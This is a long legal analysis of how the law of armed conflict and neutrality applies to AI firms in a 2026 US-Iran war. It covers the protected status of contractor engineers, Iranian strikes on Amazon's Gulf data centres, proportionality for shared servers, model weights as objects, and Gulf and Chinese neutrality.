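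An analyst who blocks an enemy cyber operation may lose protection from attack, depending on what the analyst is defending. Greipl and colleagues conclude that defending a military network could be direct participation in hostilities. The closest physical comparison is a civilian operating an anti-aircraft gun, which the Pentagon's manual lists as a clear example of direct participation. Sharing intelligence about threats to protect civilian objects is not direct participation. An analyst who keeps hackers out of a hospital is stopping an attack that the law already prohibits, so the act lacks a belligerent nexus.

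A power company that serves both homes and an air base is a harder case, because the enemy may regard it as a military objective. The analyst also may not know whether the intruder is a criminal or a foreign army. Greipl and colleagues leave this question open, but the presumption in favour of civilian protection should settle most real cases. They are clearer that people who find software flaws keep their protection even if an army uses what they found.

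### The argument over Palantir's engineers

After Iran threatened American technology companies, Feyza Gül Keskin Kalyon, a doctoral researcher at Newcastle University, examined the status of Palantir's staff for Völkerrechtsblog in July 2026. Keskin Kalyon concluded that most of them are protected from attack because their work is too far removed from any operation. This group includes engineers on the company's general AI infrastructure, data scientists on general intelligence work, and human resources staff. Employees who help operate Maven or Gotham, another Palantir system, in the campaign against Iran may lose protection while they do so.

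Keskin Kalyon's argument is most open to dispute where it covers engineers who do not know which strikes their work will support. Keskin Kalyon treats the whole American targeting campaign as the "predetermined operation" that their work may be part of, and cites in support Melzer's remark that a trainer need not know exactly when or where an attack will happen. But Melzer also wrote that preparing "a general campaign of unspecified operations" is not direct participation. If more than a month of strikes on thousands of targets counted as one operation, almost anyone who kept Maven running during those weeks would lose protection from attack.

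A narrower reading is safer and fits Melzer's examples better. It would require the engineer's work to be for a particular strike or a defined group of strikes, such as the opening night's target list, though the engineer need not know the individual buildings. This would still cover a Palantir employee who configured Maven for that list, but not one who fixed a bug in the software for all its users, including headquarters with no part in the war.

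Iran's threat cannot be justified on either reading, because it covered whole companies and an attacker has to decide person by person. Palantir's internal structure is only partly public, and an engineer's job title would not show what he or she was doing at a given time. Without good intelligence about a particular person, Iran would have to presume that the person was protected. A company can help protect its staff by keeping the few who work on operations separate from the rest, although publishing a list of those few would help an enemy target them.

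### Civilians who accompany an army and executives in uniform

Some contractors have prisoner-of-war status on capture under Article 4A(4) of the Third Geneva Convention. The provision applies in wars between states and covers people who accompany the armed forces without belonging to them, including war correspondents. The armed forces must authorise them and give them an identity card.

An engineer at a field headquarters could qualify, but the card does not permit its holder to fight. Melzer and the Pentagon both class these people as civilians, so they are protected from attack unless they take a direct part in hostilities. They also lack a soldier's immunity from prosecution for lawful acts of war. If the enemy captured an engineer who had helped plan strikes, it could hold the engineer as a prisoner of war and might also prosecute him or her under its own law. The engineer could argue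 that the state's authorisation had made a contractor a member of its armed forces, as most of Melzer's experts thought, but it would be unwise to rely on an enemy court accepting this.

Reservists are in a different position because they belong to the armed forces. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief; Kevin Weil, OpenAI's product chief at the time; and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI. The Army described them as part-time senior advisers who would help it adopt new technology.

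An officer in this position is a combatant while on duty, so the three criteria do not apply. The Department of Defense holds that the enemy may attack members of the armed forces whatever they are doing, because a commander could give them a combat role at any moment. An officer who only advises on software purchases is therefore as lawful a target as an infantry officer. Combatant status also gives the officer the right to take part in hostilities and, if captured, to be treated as a prisoner of war.

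The law is less certain when a reservist has returned to the office. Many lawyers think off-duty reservists living as civilians are protected until the army calls them up again. The Pentagon's rule on members of the armed forces does not mention reservists, and its reasoning about combat roles could extend to someone who can be recalled at short notice. Melzer largely leaves the question of membership to each country's law on enlistment and discharge. An executive who switches between the two roles several times a year comes very close to the revolving door that the Pentagon dislikes, and an enemy would be unlikely to know which role applied on a given day.

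The commission changes only the executive's status. The executive's colleagues remain civilians, and having an officer on staff does not make a software company part of the army. It does give an enemy a convenient argument that the company is part of the army, even though the other employees had no say in the commission.

### What a state owes the civilians it uses

International humanitarian law does not forbid adult civilians from taking a direct part in hostilities, so a state does not break it merely by asking an engineer to help plan a strike. But Article 58 of Additional Protocol I requires the state to protect civilians under its control, including that engineer, from the dangers of military operations "to the maximum extent feasible". Greipl and colleagues infer from this rule, and from the general duty to take constant care to spare civilians, that a state should at least warn people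 about the risks of the work it encourages them to do and recommend ways to protect themselves.

Their example is a phone app through which civilians report enemy movements. They say the app should explain the dangers when people download it and again when they use it. Installing it does not remove anyone's protection from attack, but sending the exact coordinates of a target for a coordinated attack could. The same approach would suit an AI company's staff. Before an engineer goes to a headquarters, the military could explain which tasks amount to direct participation, how long the loss of protection may last and what could happen on capture. A government might dispute that the law strictly requires this, since the duty to warn is an inference from broader rules, but giving a warning takes almost no effort. Greipl and colleagues also advise companies to train the employees concerned in the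 law of war.

Rodenhäuser and colleagues recommend first that states keep civilians away from such work as far as feasible. If a state does want civilians close to the fighting, they recommend that it bring them into the armed forces or, failing that, inform them of the risks and their obligations.

Enlisting would improve some employees' legal position and leave others much worse off. An engineer who prepares strikes every day may already be a lawful target at all times, and would gain a soldier's immunity from prosecution and a clear right to prisoner-of-war status. An engineer who trains general-purpose models would lose almost complete protection from attack and gain very little. The Army's 2025 commissions went to senior executives with advisory jobs, although the engineers who work beside the officers planning the strikes have the most to gain from joining.

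## When a data centre may lawfully be attacked

A data centre can become a lawful target even if nobody who works there takes part in the fighting, because its status depends on how an army uses it. This became a practical question on the second day of the war with Iran.

### The strikes on Amazon

On 1 March 2026 Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and set them on fire. A third, in Bahrain, also suffered damage. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* notes reports that the drone came down near it, so Iran may have missed or been aiming at something else. People in the region lost access to banking, payment and delivery apps, according to Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). Amazon groups its data centres into zones so that one can take over when another fails, but *The Legal and Policy Fallout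 from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) points out that the strikes crippled two of the three Emirati zones at once.

The United States and Israel retaliated by bombing at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March, according to *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026). A CNN article in Egypt Independent, *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), mentions only one. Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology sites in the region that they planned to strike, including sites owned by Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir. Days after the threat of 31 March against American companies and their staff, Iran threatened to annihilate Stargate UAE, a $30 billion data centre planned for Abu Dhabi whose backers include OpenAI.

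Fighting resumed in July after an interim ceasefire collapsed. On 21 July the Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent confirmation the next day, and Amazon's status page could not show whether the hub had been destroyed because the Bahrain region had already been offline for months. Satellite images later supported the claim, according to The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims* (2026).

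On 15 September Amazon said that it could not restore data held only in its Bahrain region, where several zones were damaged (TechSpot, *US-Iran war permanently damaged Amazon's AWS infrastructure in the Middle East*, 2026). *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon said the same of one Emirati zone. The March strikes impaired only one zone in Bahrain, so later attacks probably added to the damage, but it is unclear how much of it dates from July.

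The destruction is therefore well established, but Iran's justification for it is not. In March the Fars news agency said the Guards had struck the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. In July Iran said it was retaliating for an American strike on the unfinished Darkhovin nuclear power plant. It also said that Amazon provided cloud services for US military intelligence.

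### Whether the building is a military objective

A data centre is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and an attacker would gain a definite military advantage by destroying, capturing or disabling it. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I requires the contribution to come from the object's nature, location, purpose or use, and the advantage to exist "in the circumstances ruling at the time". This definition is also customary law, so it binds Iran, Israel and the United States, which are not parties to the Protocol.

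A commercial data centre is not inherently military, so it can normally qualify as a military objective only through its current use or its purpose, meaning what an army intends to do with it later. Attackers have to assess each building separately. Amazon's share of the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud programme shows that the company works for the military, but it is no evidence about a particular building in Bahrain.

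The contribution can be fairly small. A data centre clearly makes one if it processes intelligence, supports planning or runs a model for a targeting staff. Just Security gives the example of storing park rangers' personnel files, which does not count as a contribution even if the rangers' employer is part of the army.

Whether an AI developer's data centre is a lawful target depends largely on when the work takes place. A centre can become a target if it retrains or runs a model for an army during a war, but not merely because a company trained the model there before the war. It is harder to classify a centre that is training a new general-purpose model that an army might buy. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* discusses a similar case from Ukraine's July 2026 strikes on warehouses of the Russian retailer Wildberries. Electronic parts that could go into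 drones, but that no military buyer has yet ordered, remain civilian. By the same reasoning, the training centre would remain civilian until the attacker had reliable evidence that an army was going to use it.

The advantage from an attack must be military and concrete, which excludes political gains and economic harm. It must also exist at the time of the attack, because a building becomes civilian again when its military use ends and nobody has good reason to expect it to resume. This weakens the legal case for Iran's July strike, which hit an Amazon cloud region that customers had been unable to use for months. If the servers were idle, Iran could justify the strike only by expected future military use. A military customer may still have been running something there despite the public outage, but Iran has published nothing to show this.

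Iran's reason for the March attack is worse because, taken literally, it is an admission that Iran did not know what the building was for. The prevailing view is that an attacker in doubt must presume an object is civilian, so it cannot bomb a building to find out its use. The statement may simply have been badly worded, since it is hard to see how a drone strike could identify a building's use.

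Retaliation would not give Iran a legal justification either. A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act meant to force an enemy back into compliance with the law. Lawyers disagree about whether customary law bans all reprisals against civilian objects. Even those who would allow some require a warning, a demand that the enemy stop, and a decision at a very senior level. The target must also belong to the state that committed the original violation, so Iran could not lawfully answer an American strike on Darkhovin by destroying a civilian building in Bahrain.

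There is no public evidence that the Gulf centres stored data or ran AI for the US military. The US military uses Amazon's cloud, but its rules require contractors to keep its data in the United States or on US military premises unless an official authorises otherwise, so storage in a commercial building in the Gulf is unlikely. It is more plausible that the centres ran AI for urgent operations, because distance adds delay. Other armed forces in the region may also have been customers.

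Lawyers differ over how much to conclude from this. Moffet and Travers call the Iranian attacks likely war crimes. The researcher Vincent Boulanin told Euronews (2026) that the target was very likely "pure civilian infrastructure". ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) gives more weight to possible military use but finds that the public record does not show that the strikes were lawful. Just Security considers a definitive judgment impossible. Iran might hold unpublished intelligence, but on what is known, the March strikes look unlawful, mainly because Iran's own explanation suggests that it meant to establish the facts only after attacking.

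### Objects that only sustain a war

The United States reads the first condition more broadly than most states do. The Pentagon's manual extends "effective contribution" to an enemy's "war-sustaining" capability, which can include industries whose income pays for the war, with oil exports as the usual example. A refinery that fuels tanks is a military objective on any view, but only the American view includes a refinery that just earns foreign currency.

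Most states and scholars reject the American reading because almost any productive business helps to finance a government at war. The military gain is also uncertain, since lost revenue affects the fighting only indirectly, through markets, budgets and procurement decisions. The chance that an attack might push the enemy into negotiating does not make it lawful either, although a tribunal on the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia came close to accepting that argument.

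The dispute matters for data centres because Iran's strategy, as CNN describes it, is to counter military power with economic pain. The Gulf states have pledged more than $2 trillion in AI-related investments with the United States, so their data centres are obvious targets. On the majority view, causing economic pain is not a legal ground for attacking them. On the American view, Iran could argue that a profitable data centre sustains an enemy's war, but it would still have to show that the attack offered a definite military advantage. An enemy could use the same argument to attack data centres in the United States, which has about 45 percent of the world's total.

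### A shared data centre, worked through

Suppose a data centre in a single building on the edge of a city provides 5 percent of its computing to a military command, which uses it to run targeting software. The rest serves two hospitals, a bank and several thousand online shops. An enemy wants to destroy the building with a missile.

The small military share does not protect the data centre. If the software makes an effective contribution to military action and losing it would set back the command's operations, most lawyers would treat the whole building as a military objective. A minority would treat only the military part as an objective if the attacker could identify that part and hit it alone. An attacker firing a missile at a hall of networked servers can rarely do this. A neighbouring building that runs only civilian services would remain protected on either view, even if both buildings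 belonged to the same Amazon zone.

The attacker has to know which data centre the command uses, for what purpose, and whether the command still uses it. Encryption makes this difficult, because an enemy watching the network might see heavy traffic between a headquarters and the building but be unable to tell target lists from leave requests. The host may not know either. Microsoft, for example, did not know that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing phone calls on its cloud. Cloud software can also move a task to another building in minutes, so correct intelligence may soon be out of date. If the attacker cannot resolve these doubts, it must treat the building as civilian.

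Even with good intelligence, an attacker must compare the civilian harm it expects with the "concrete and direct military advantage" it anticipates, and cancel the attack if the harm would be excessive. No formula exists for this comparison. The harm includes death, injury and damage to civilian objects, and the ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) says the attacker must assess all reasonably foreseeable effects, direct and indirect.

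Harm to technicians on the night shift counts, unless they have lost protection through their own work. Patient deaths caused by a hospital losing access to its records also count, if the attacker could have foreseen them. Lawfare gives the similar example of a data centre that controls a heating plant in winter. If the bank's customers lose access to their accounts for a few days, that is an inconvenience, which does not count unless it leads to physical harm, such as severe hunger. The shops' lost sales do not count either. The law is unsettled on whether the breakdown of a civilian system counts as harm when nothing is physically damaged.

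It is also disputed whether damage to the bank's own servers counts as civilian loss. The United States and Israel hold that once an indivisible building is a military objective, damage to its civilian parts does not count. The ICRC would count the civilian servers. In a building where 95 percent of the machines serve civilians, this difference could change whether the attack is lawful. Both sides would count harm to the patients.

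Encryption creates a second difficulty because it hides a data centre's use by hospitals as well as by military command. An attacker is responsible only for harm it could reasonably foresee, so not knowing who uses the data centre could make an attack look more proportionate than it is. This should be a weak excuse, because any planner can guess that a large commercial data centre beside a city serves hospitals and banks, and the duty to take precautions requires the attacker to try to find out.

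How much the attacker gains depends on whether the command can move its software elsewhere. If a spare copy in another country takes over within minutes, the missile interrupts the command's work only briefly, and even moderate civilian harm might be excessive. If the building holds scarce AI chips that the command cannot replace, the advantage could be considerable. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, argues that an assessment of definite military advantage must ignore such backups. Just Security agrees that backups do not usually stop a centre from being a military objective, but counts them when assessing proportionality. This is more convincing, because an attacker who ignored the backups would be weighing real civilian losses against an advantage it did not expect to get.

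Backups protect civilians too, but probably less evenly. The data Amazon could not restore in September was data customers had kept only in the damaged locations. A military command is likely to pay for a copy in another region, while a small clinic may not. A strike could then permanently destroy the clinic's data while doing little harm to the command.

The attacker must also look for a less harmful way to get the same result, such as using a cyber operation to cut off the command's access or striking when few people are at work. Moffet and Travers go further and argue that bombing a shared centre may be indiscriminate, because a bomb cannot single out the military servers. Their argument holds if the military servers are the target, but under the majority view the target is the building, so their concern about hospitals and water systems is a strong argument about proportionality instead.

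In this example, the attack would probably be unlawful if the command had a backup and the hospitals did not. It might be lawful if the command depended on the building during a battle, the hospitals could switch to another region, and few people were inside.

### Data and model weights

Servers are objects, but lawyers disagree about whether the data on them is too. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought data is not an object because it is intangible. Those who disagree argue that a society can suffer as much from losing its land registry or medical archive as from losing a building.

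The ICRC told states in July 2026 that it was critical to protect digital data "against damage and destruction". Its legal blog still lists the protection of civilian data as a question needing closer examination (ICRC's *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict* (2026)). CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* describes files that customers will never recover after the Iranian strikes. If data is not legally an object, that loss does not count in its own right when an attacker weighs civilian harm.

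If data counts as an object, military data could be a military objective, which is a drawback for its owners. UNIDIR raises this possibility for data that armies store in shared centres. The same argument applies to model weights, the billions of numbers, set by training, that make up a model. When a missile destroys a server and the weights on it, the status of the building determines whether the attack is lawful. The status of the weights would matter mainly in a cyber operation that erased or altered them but left the hardware working.

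If weights are objects, each copy would presumably need its own assessment. The copy that planners use on a military network could be a military objective, while an identical copy that helps a bank answer letters would be civilian. Erasing the military copy would bring little advantage if the developer could supply another the same day. An enemy might then claim that the developer's stored copy was also a target because the army could use it as a replacement. The enemy would need reliable evidence that the army was going to use that copy, and would have to consider every civilian service that depended on it.

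If model weights do not count as objects, an enemy could erase a bank's model without breaking the rule against attacking civilian objects, as long as the attack had no physical effects. This is a serious gap because so many civilian services run on software. The better rule would protect civilian data and weights as objects, and accept that military copies may be targets.

### Separating military from civilian computing

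In 2023 the Red Cross told tech companies to keep military and civilian computing apart, either physically or technically, according to The Record's *Red Cross says tech companies should protect civilians during conflicts*. The Red Cross's July 2026 paper recommends that states do the same "to the extent feasible".

For states this is partly a legal duty, because the rule on feasible precautions that protects a company's engineers also protects the civilians who rely on its servers. Moffet and Travers think the duty requires separate buildings, and compare a shared data centre to a munitions factory in a residential district. UNIDIR leaves the question open. An army may consider the success of its operations when deciding what is feasible, so it is hard to argue that the law demands separate buildings in every case. But an army that chose a shared building only because it was cheaper would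 have a poor defence.

Technical separation uses software or different machines to keep military and civilian data apart. This can stop a cyberattack on one from spreading to the other, but it does little against a missile, which can destroy all the servers in the same hall. Physical separation protects against both kinds of attack. South Korea built a dedicated defence data centre, and a North Korean attack on it in 2017 did not affect civilian services. Amazon sells the Pentagon self-contained modular data centres that can operate away from its commercial sites.

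A separate military data centre needs its own power, cooling, staff and backup sites. The army also loses the main benefit of a commercial cloud, which is being able to rent a lot of computing for just a few days. Instead, it has to buy enough for its busiest day and leave much of it idle the rest of the time. UNIDIR says that only commercial providers can currently manage computing on the scale armies want, and Israel has argued that they offer capabilities its own data centres lack. For the most secret work, though, governments already budget for much of the cost of separation because they keep classified systems apart for security.

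A more awkward objection is that separation makes the military part easier to identify as a target. An enemy that finds a dedicated military data centre has no doubt about its status and few civilian losses to weigh. The company's employees there would be in more danger, and the army would lose whatever protection it had gained from the hospitals next door. But that protection comes from putting patients at risk, and an army has no right to it. A dedicated site can also be placed on a base that already has air defences. An insurer told CNN that little can be done to harden a commercial data centre against bombs and drones.

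Separation is less useful against an enemy that wants to hit the civilian part. Iran's list of 29 sites covered companies with very different roles, and proof that a data centre served only banks would not deter an attacker seeking economic damage. *In the Line of Fire* (O'Grady, 2026) advises companies both to separate their civilian facilities and to signal which ones they are. An enemy may not believe the signal, particularly if it cannot see inside the building, but having received it, the enemy would find it harder to claim an honest mistake.

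SMEX, a digital-rights group in the Middle East, wants governments, data centre operators and their tenants to take precautions so that the centres do not become lawful targets. If an army has to share a data centre, Just Security suggests at least keeping military work separate from health and banking data. Separation would cost much less than a second data centre, and a hospital could ask for it in its contract with the cloud provider.

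## What an AI supplier does to its host state's neutrality

When Iran fired at a data centre in Bahrain, it also used force on the territory of a state that had not joined the war. The test for military objectives determines whether the building was a lawful target, while the law of neutrality governs whether the host state did anything wrong by letting an army use the building.

Only states have duties under the law of neutrality, so a company that calls itself neutral is describing a policy. Microsoft made the best-known pledge of this kind in February 2017, when its president, Brad Smith, told a security conference in San Francisco that the technology industry should become a "trusted and neutral digital Switzerland". Under his proposal, companies would protect customers everywhere and not help any government attack them.

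In Ukraine, Microsoft kept its promise not to attack but did not stay neutral. EuRepoC (2023) credits Microsoft and the security firm ESET with helping Ukraine's cyber emergency team limit the damage from Russian malware such as Industroyer2. In March 2022 Microsoft also stopped new sales in Russia. A Swiss government that defended one side's networks and stopped new sales to the other would not be neutral. Microsoft's policy is still coherent if, as Smith could argue, the pledge was always about defending customers and Russia was the one attacking them.

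If Microsoft's choice of a side breached neutrality, the breach was the US government's, not the company's. Michael Schmitt told the journalist Kim Zetter that "Microsoft doesn't violate neutrality, it's a violation of the United States" if Washington lets a company use American territory in an unneutral way. *No, Tech Companies and Cybersecurity Firms Aren't Close to Becoming Direct Participants*, a pwnallthethings blog post that quotes Schmitt, argues that Microsoft's defensive work came nowhere near causing such a violation.

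### The 1907 rules and an AI service

The main written rules on neutrality in land war are in the *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons* (1907), which delegates at The Hague drew up when radio was new. The treaty has little direct force in the Iran war, because Article 20 says it applies only between parties, and only if every belligerent is a party. Kudrin (2026) points out in *The U.S.-Iran War* that the Gulf states never joined. But many scholars regard the law of neutrality as customary law, which binds every state, so the treaty's wording still matters.

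Under Article 7, a neutral state need not prevent private companies from exporting arms, or "anything which can be of use to an army or a fleet", to a belligerent. This rule fits a finished model that a company hands over as a file well. Claude reached the Pentagon in roughly this way, and a neutral government would have no duty to stop one of its companies from making the same kind of delivery. The government may not supply war material itself, but the line between private and state supply has blurred since 1907 because governments now license most arms exports. A sale to one belligerent is hard to treat as purely private when the government has licensed it.

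Under Article 8, a neutral state need not stop belligerents from using telegraph or telephone cables or wireless equipment, whether the state or a company owns them. If an officer's questions to a model merely pass through a neutral country's cables, Article 8 is the natural rule. It is less suited to the servers that answer those questions, because an AI service sends back an analysis the officer did not have, whereas a telegraph company delivered the message it was given. *The Law of Neutrality in Cyberspace* (Cordey and Kohler, 2021) describes a similar argument about cyberattacks, which some scholars think have more in common with weapons than with telegrams.

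Article 3 is stricter. It forbids a belligerent to build a wireless station or other apparatus on neutral territory to communicate with its forces. It also forbids a belligerent to use a station it built there before the war "for purely military purposes" and never opened to public messages. Article 5 obliges the neutral state to prevent both. A server hall that an army builds in a neutral country to send data to its troops would probably break the first ban. It is much harder to apply either ban to a commercial cloud, because the army is only one customer of a service open to everybody.

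This is hard to reconcile with the Red Cross's advice to separate military from civilian computing. A separate military data hall on neutral soil looks more like the forbidden wireless station than a few rented racks in a shared building do. A neutral government that wants to protect both its hospitals and its neutrality would do best to exclude military customers altogether.

An older and broader idea is that neutral territory must not become a base of operations. The 1907 convention on naval war applies it to ports and waters. An AI service that takes in an army's intelligence every morning and returns a list of targets does the work of a headquarters staff, so if its servers are in a neutral country, part of the headquarters is there too. A base of operations therefore seems a better comparison for a hosted targeting service than an export or a telegraph line. But governments have barely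 considered the matter. Cordey and Kohler found only six states that had addressed neutrality in their published views on international law in cyberspace, all of them briefly, and found no publicly known practice.

The choice of comparison also affects whether a company may pick its customers. Under Article 9, a neutral state that restricts exports or communications must restrict both belligerents alike. It must also make private owners of cables and wireless equipment observe "the same obligation", but the article places no such duty on private exporters. So an AI company that counts as an exporter may sell to one army and refuse the other, but if it counts as a communications company, its government may have to make it treat them equally.

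Articles 16 to 18 deal with individuals. Citizens of a neutral state count as neutrals until they commit hostile acts against a belligerent or act in favour of one, for instance by enlisting. Article 18 exempts people who furnish supplies or loans, provided that neither they nor the supplies come from the other side's territory. It also exempts services, but only in policing and civil administration. An engineer who sells a neutral country's software to an army falls within the first exemption, but running the army's analysis week after week is a military service, which neither exemption covers.

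If the engineer loses this position, the belligerent may treat them no more harshly than it could treat an enemy national who did the same thing. The engineer therefore has the same protection from attack as an enemy civilian. As pwnallthethings notes, that protection does not depend on treating both sides alike.

Article 6 may not cover engineers who work remotely for a belligerent. It relieves a neutral state of responsibility for people who cross the border one by one to offer their services to a belligerent, while Article 4 forbids forming corps of combatants or opening recruiting agencies on neutral soil. The Lieber Institute's *Cyber Neutrality, Cyber Recruitment, and Cyber Assistance to Ukraine* considers whether online volunteers cross a "digital frontier" and so fall under Article 6. If they do not, the state's position depends on how far a government organised them. A few engineers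 who log in from home are unlikely to amount to a corps.

### A warship and some radio stations

An older case shows the limit of Article 7, which seems to let a neutral government ignore what its companies do. In July 1862 a ship later named the Alabama left Birkenhead, near Liverpool. Laird, a private firm, had built it for the Confederacy in the American Civil War. The US consul in Liverpool had been sending British officials evidence of the ship's purpose for weeks, but the order to hold it came too late. The Alabama took on its guns near the Azores and later captured or burned about 65 merchant ships.

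The United States demanded compensation. In 1871 the two governments agreed to apply the rule that a neutral must use "due diligence" to stop anyone from fitting out a ship that it has "reasonable ground to believe" will make war on a friendly state. The following year five arbitrators in Geneva ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million in gold for the damage done by the Alabama and two other ships. They rejected Britain's argument that its law had given ministers too little power to act.

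The decision made Britain answerable for a ship that was nearly ready to fight, in a port the government controlled, after a warning with evidence. It did not cover everything British factories sold to the Confederacy. Like the ship, a hosted AI service can begin to work against the buyer's enemy without any further step by the buyer. It is harder to show that the host government knew about the use. A government that knows only that a foreign army rents some cloud computing has little reason to suspect a targeting system. Once the other side sends it account names and dates, however, it could not plead that it had no law for inspecting data centres.

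A neutral state can also choose to do more than Article 8 requires. On 5 August 1914, while the United States was neutral, President Woodrow Wilson banned radio stations in the country from handling messages "of an unneutral nature", and the Navy soon put censors in the stations. Stations could send coded messages only if the censor had the code. In September the Navy shut a Nantucket station belonging to the American branch of Marconi, a British company, after a dispute over censorship. That month it also took control of a German-built station at Tuckerton, New Jersey, and in July 1915 it took control of another at Sayville, New York.

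Germany complained that this was unequal treatment. Britain had cut the German transatlantic cables at the start of the war, so Germany needed radio, while the Allies could still use cables that the United States did not censor. Washington answered that radio, unlike cable, could carry orders directly to a warship at sea.

A neutral government could regulate AI on the same principle, by banning every belligerent from using servers on its soil for targeting while still allowing translation and payroll. The ban would run into the same two problems as in 1914: it would hurt whichever army depended more on foreign computing, and inspectors would have to read the traffic. Inspection would be harder now, because the Navy could insist on seeing the code, whereas a cloud provider often cannot see what its own customers are doing.

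### A Gulf state that hosts the servers

Suppose that US forces run part of their targeting software in a commercial data centre in the Gulf. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) asserts that this happened, and that the cloud serving Gulf banks was also processing targeting data. Its evidence is that Claude runs on Amazon's infrastructure and that US forces reportedly used Claude, but this does not show where the servers were. The scenario still matters because a military customer could easily make such an arrangement without the host government noticing.

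The host would have trouble reconciling an AI supplier's support for a belligerent with its own public position. The United Arab Emirates declared that it would not let anyone use its territory, airspace or waters for "hostile military actions against Iran", and would provide no logistical support for them. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait made similar promises about their territory. Dawn's *Legal vs political neutrality* (2026), an opinion article by a former Pakistani law minister, calls this political neutrality and urges Iran to respect it. But all three states host American forces, and a neutral state would be legally required to close the bases and intern the troops.

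Redaelli and Bultrini (2026), in *Gulf States and Iran*, conclude that neutrality was never a realistic option for the Gulf governments and call them non-belligerents, meaning states that support one side without becoming a party to the war. Italy and Germany were non-belligerents in 2003, when they let American forces use their bases and airspace for the invasion of Iraq. Lottaz, in *Gulf Limbo*, goes further and argues that hosting bases from which the United States launches strikes makes a state a co-belligerent. That would make many governments parties to wars in which they did no fighting, so non-belligerency better describes what states do.

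Kudrin applies Article 3 to the bases by reading its ban on pre-war installations as covering any military site, but the article covers only communications stations. The duty not to let a belligerent use neutral territory as a base is enough to support the conclusion without Article 3.

A rented server adds very little to a state's breach of neutrality if the state already hosts an American air base. It would matter much more in a country with no foreign troops, where the data centre might be the state's only link to the war. American ownership of the data centre would not change this, because the Tallinn Manual's chapter on *Neutrality* counts private computer infrastructure on neutral soil as neutral, including civilian infrastructure owned by a belligerent.

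### Chinese companies and Iran

The second case, in which a company from a neutral state sells analysis to only one side, is close to what the US government says Chinese companies did for Iran.

The best evidence concerns a satellite. *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases* (2026), a Financial Times investigation published in The Irish Times, describes leaked Iranian military documents. According to these documents, Iran's Revolutionary Guards agreed in September 2024 to pay about $36.6 million for control of TEE-01B, a satellite that the Chinese company Earth Eye had built and launched. It can show objects about half a metre across, whereas the Guards' best previous satellite had a resolution of about five metres, too coarse to identify an aircraft. According to the leaked logs, TEE-01B photographed Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia on 13, 14 and 15 March 2026. On 14 March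 President Trump confirmed that Iran had hit American planes there.

Under the same agreement, another Chinese company, Emposat, gave the Guards software and access to its commercial ground stations in several regions, through which they could command the satellite and receive its pictures. According to the former CIA analyst Jim Lamson, this was attractive because missiles can easily reach a ground station in Iran, but "You can't just hit a Chinese ground station located in another country."

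Beijing called the report untrue, according to Prothom Alo's *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases, FT reports* (2026). One of the Chinese companies accused of helping Iran said in April that it knew of no Iranian or other military users of its services, according to China in Space's *U.S. Sanctions Three Chinese Space Firms Over Alleged Iran Ties*. The documents are still hard to dismiss, because the contract, the lists of coordinates and the dates of the attacks match.

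The evidence about AI is weaker. MizarVision, a company in Hangzhou, uses AI to label aircraft, ships and missile batteries in satellite images, and it posted pictures of the American build-up before the war. Army Recognition reports that US Defense Intelligence Agency officials believe the Guards used these images to plan strikes. But The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* (2026) found American officials and experts divided over whether such tools were a real threat. Another Hangzhou company, Jing'an, claimed to have recorded communications between two B-2 stealth bombers and later deleted the recording. Both companies were trying to sell their services, and American officials doubted that Chinese firms could break into such communications.

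The most serious allegation came in September, when US officials told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese entities had supplied Iran with images of Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan before and after a strike on 17 July. The strike killed three American soldiers in their sleeping quarters. i24NEWS's *US links Chinese satellite imagery to Iranian strike that killed 3 troops* (2026) reports that the officials would not name the suppliers and did not accuse the Chinese government of direct involvement. Chinese officials rejected the claim and asked for evidence. The images would have been useful for choosing a building and checking the damage, but nobody has shown publicly that the strike depended on them.

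Washington had already responded with sanctions. On 8 May the US State Department's *Disrupting Iran's Overseas Military Procurement Networks* (2026) named three Chinese companies. It said that Earth Eye had provided imagery to Iran and that Chang Guang, a satellite operator, had collected images of American and allied bases to meet Iranian requests. The department accused MizarVision only of publishing open-source images of US military activity, and it did not list Emposat. It relied on an executive order about Iran's arms trade and on United Nations measures that returned in September 2025 and that China regards as invalid. It did not accuse China of breaking neutrality, perhaps because the United States has itself been giving Ukraine intelligence for years.

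Under the 1907 rules, China has a fairly good defence for much of this. A private sale of a satellite before the war is an export under Article 7. Ground stations open to paying customers look like the private wireless equipment in Article 8, and MizarVision's posts were available to everyone, including the Pentagon. The defence fails if the state was the real supplier. A former Western intelligence official told the Financial Times that no Chinese company could launch a satellite without approval from somebody in the administration. Approving a launch makes a claim of ignorance less believable, but it is not the same as approving wartime targeting.

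If the Alabama rule extends beyond ships, it puts more pressure on Beijing. American officials have now raised the matter directly, as the consul in Liverpool did in 1862. If they handed over the suppliers' names and records, China could no longer answer by asking for proof. *Mandatory Neutrality Law in Contemporary Perspective* (Tang, 2026) goes further than the text of Article 7, arguing that neutrality can restrict even the private sharing of intelligence for cyber defence in some cases. On that view, neutrality would clearly restrict sharing imagery of an air base.

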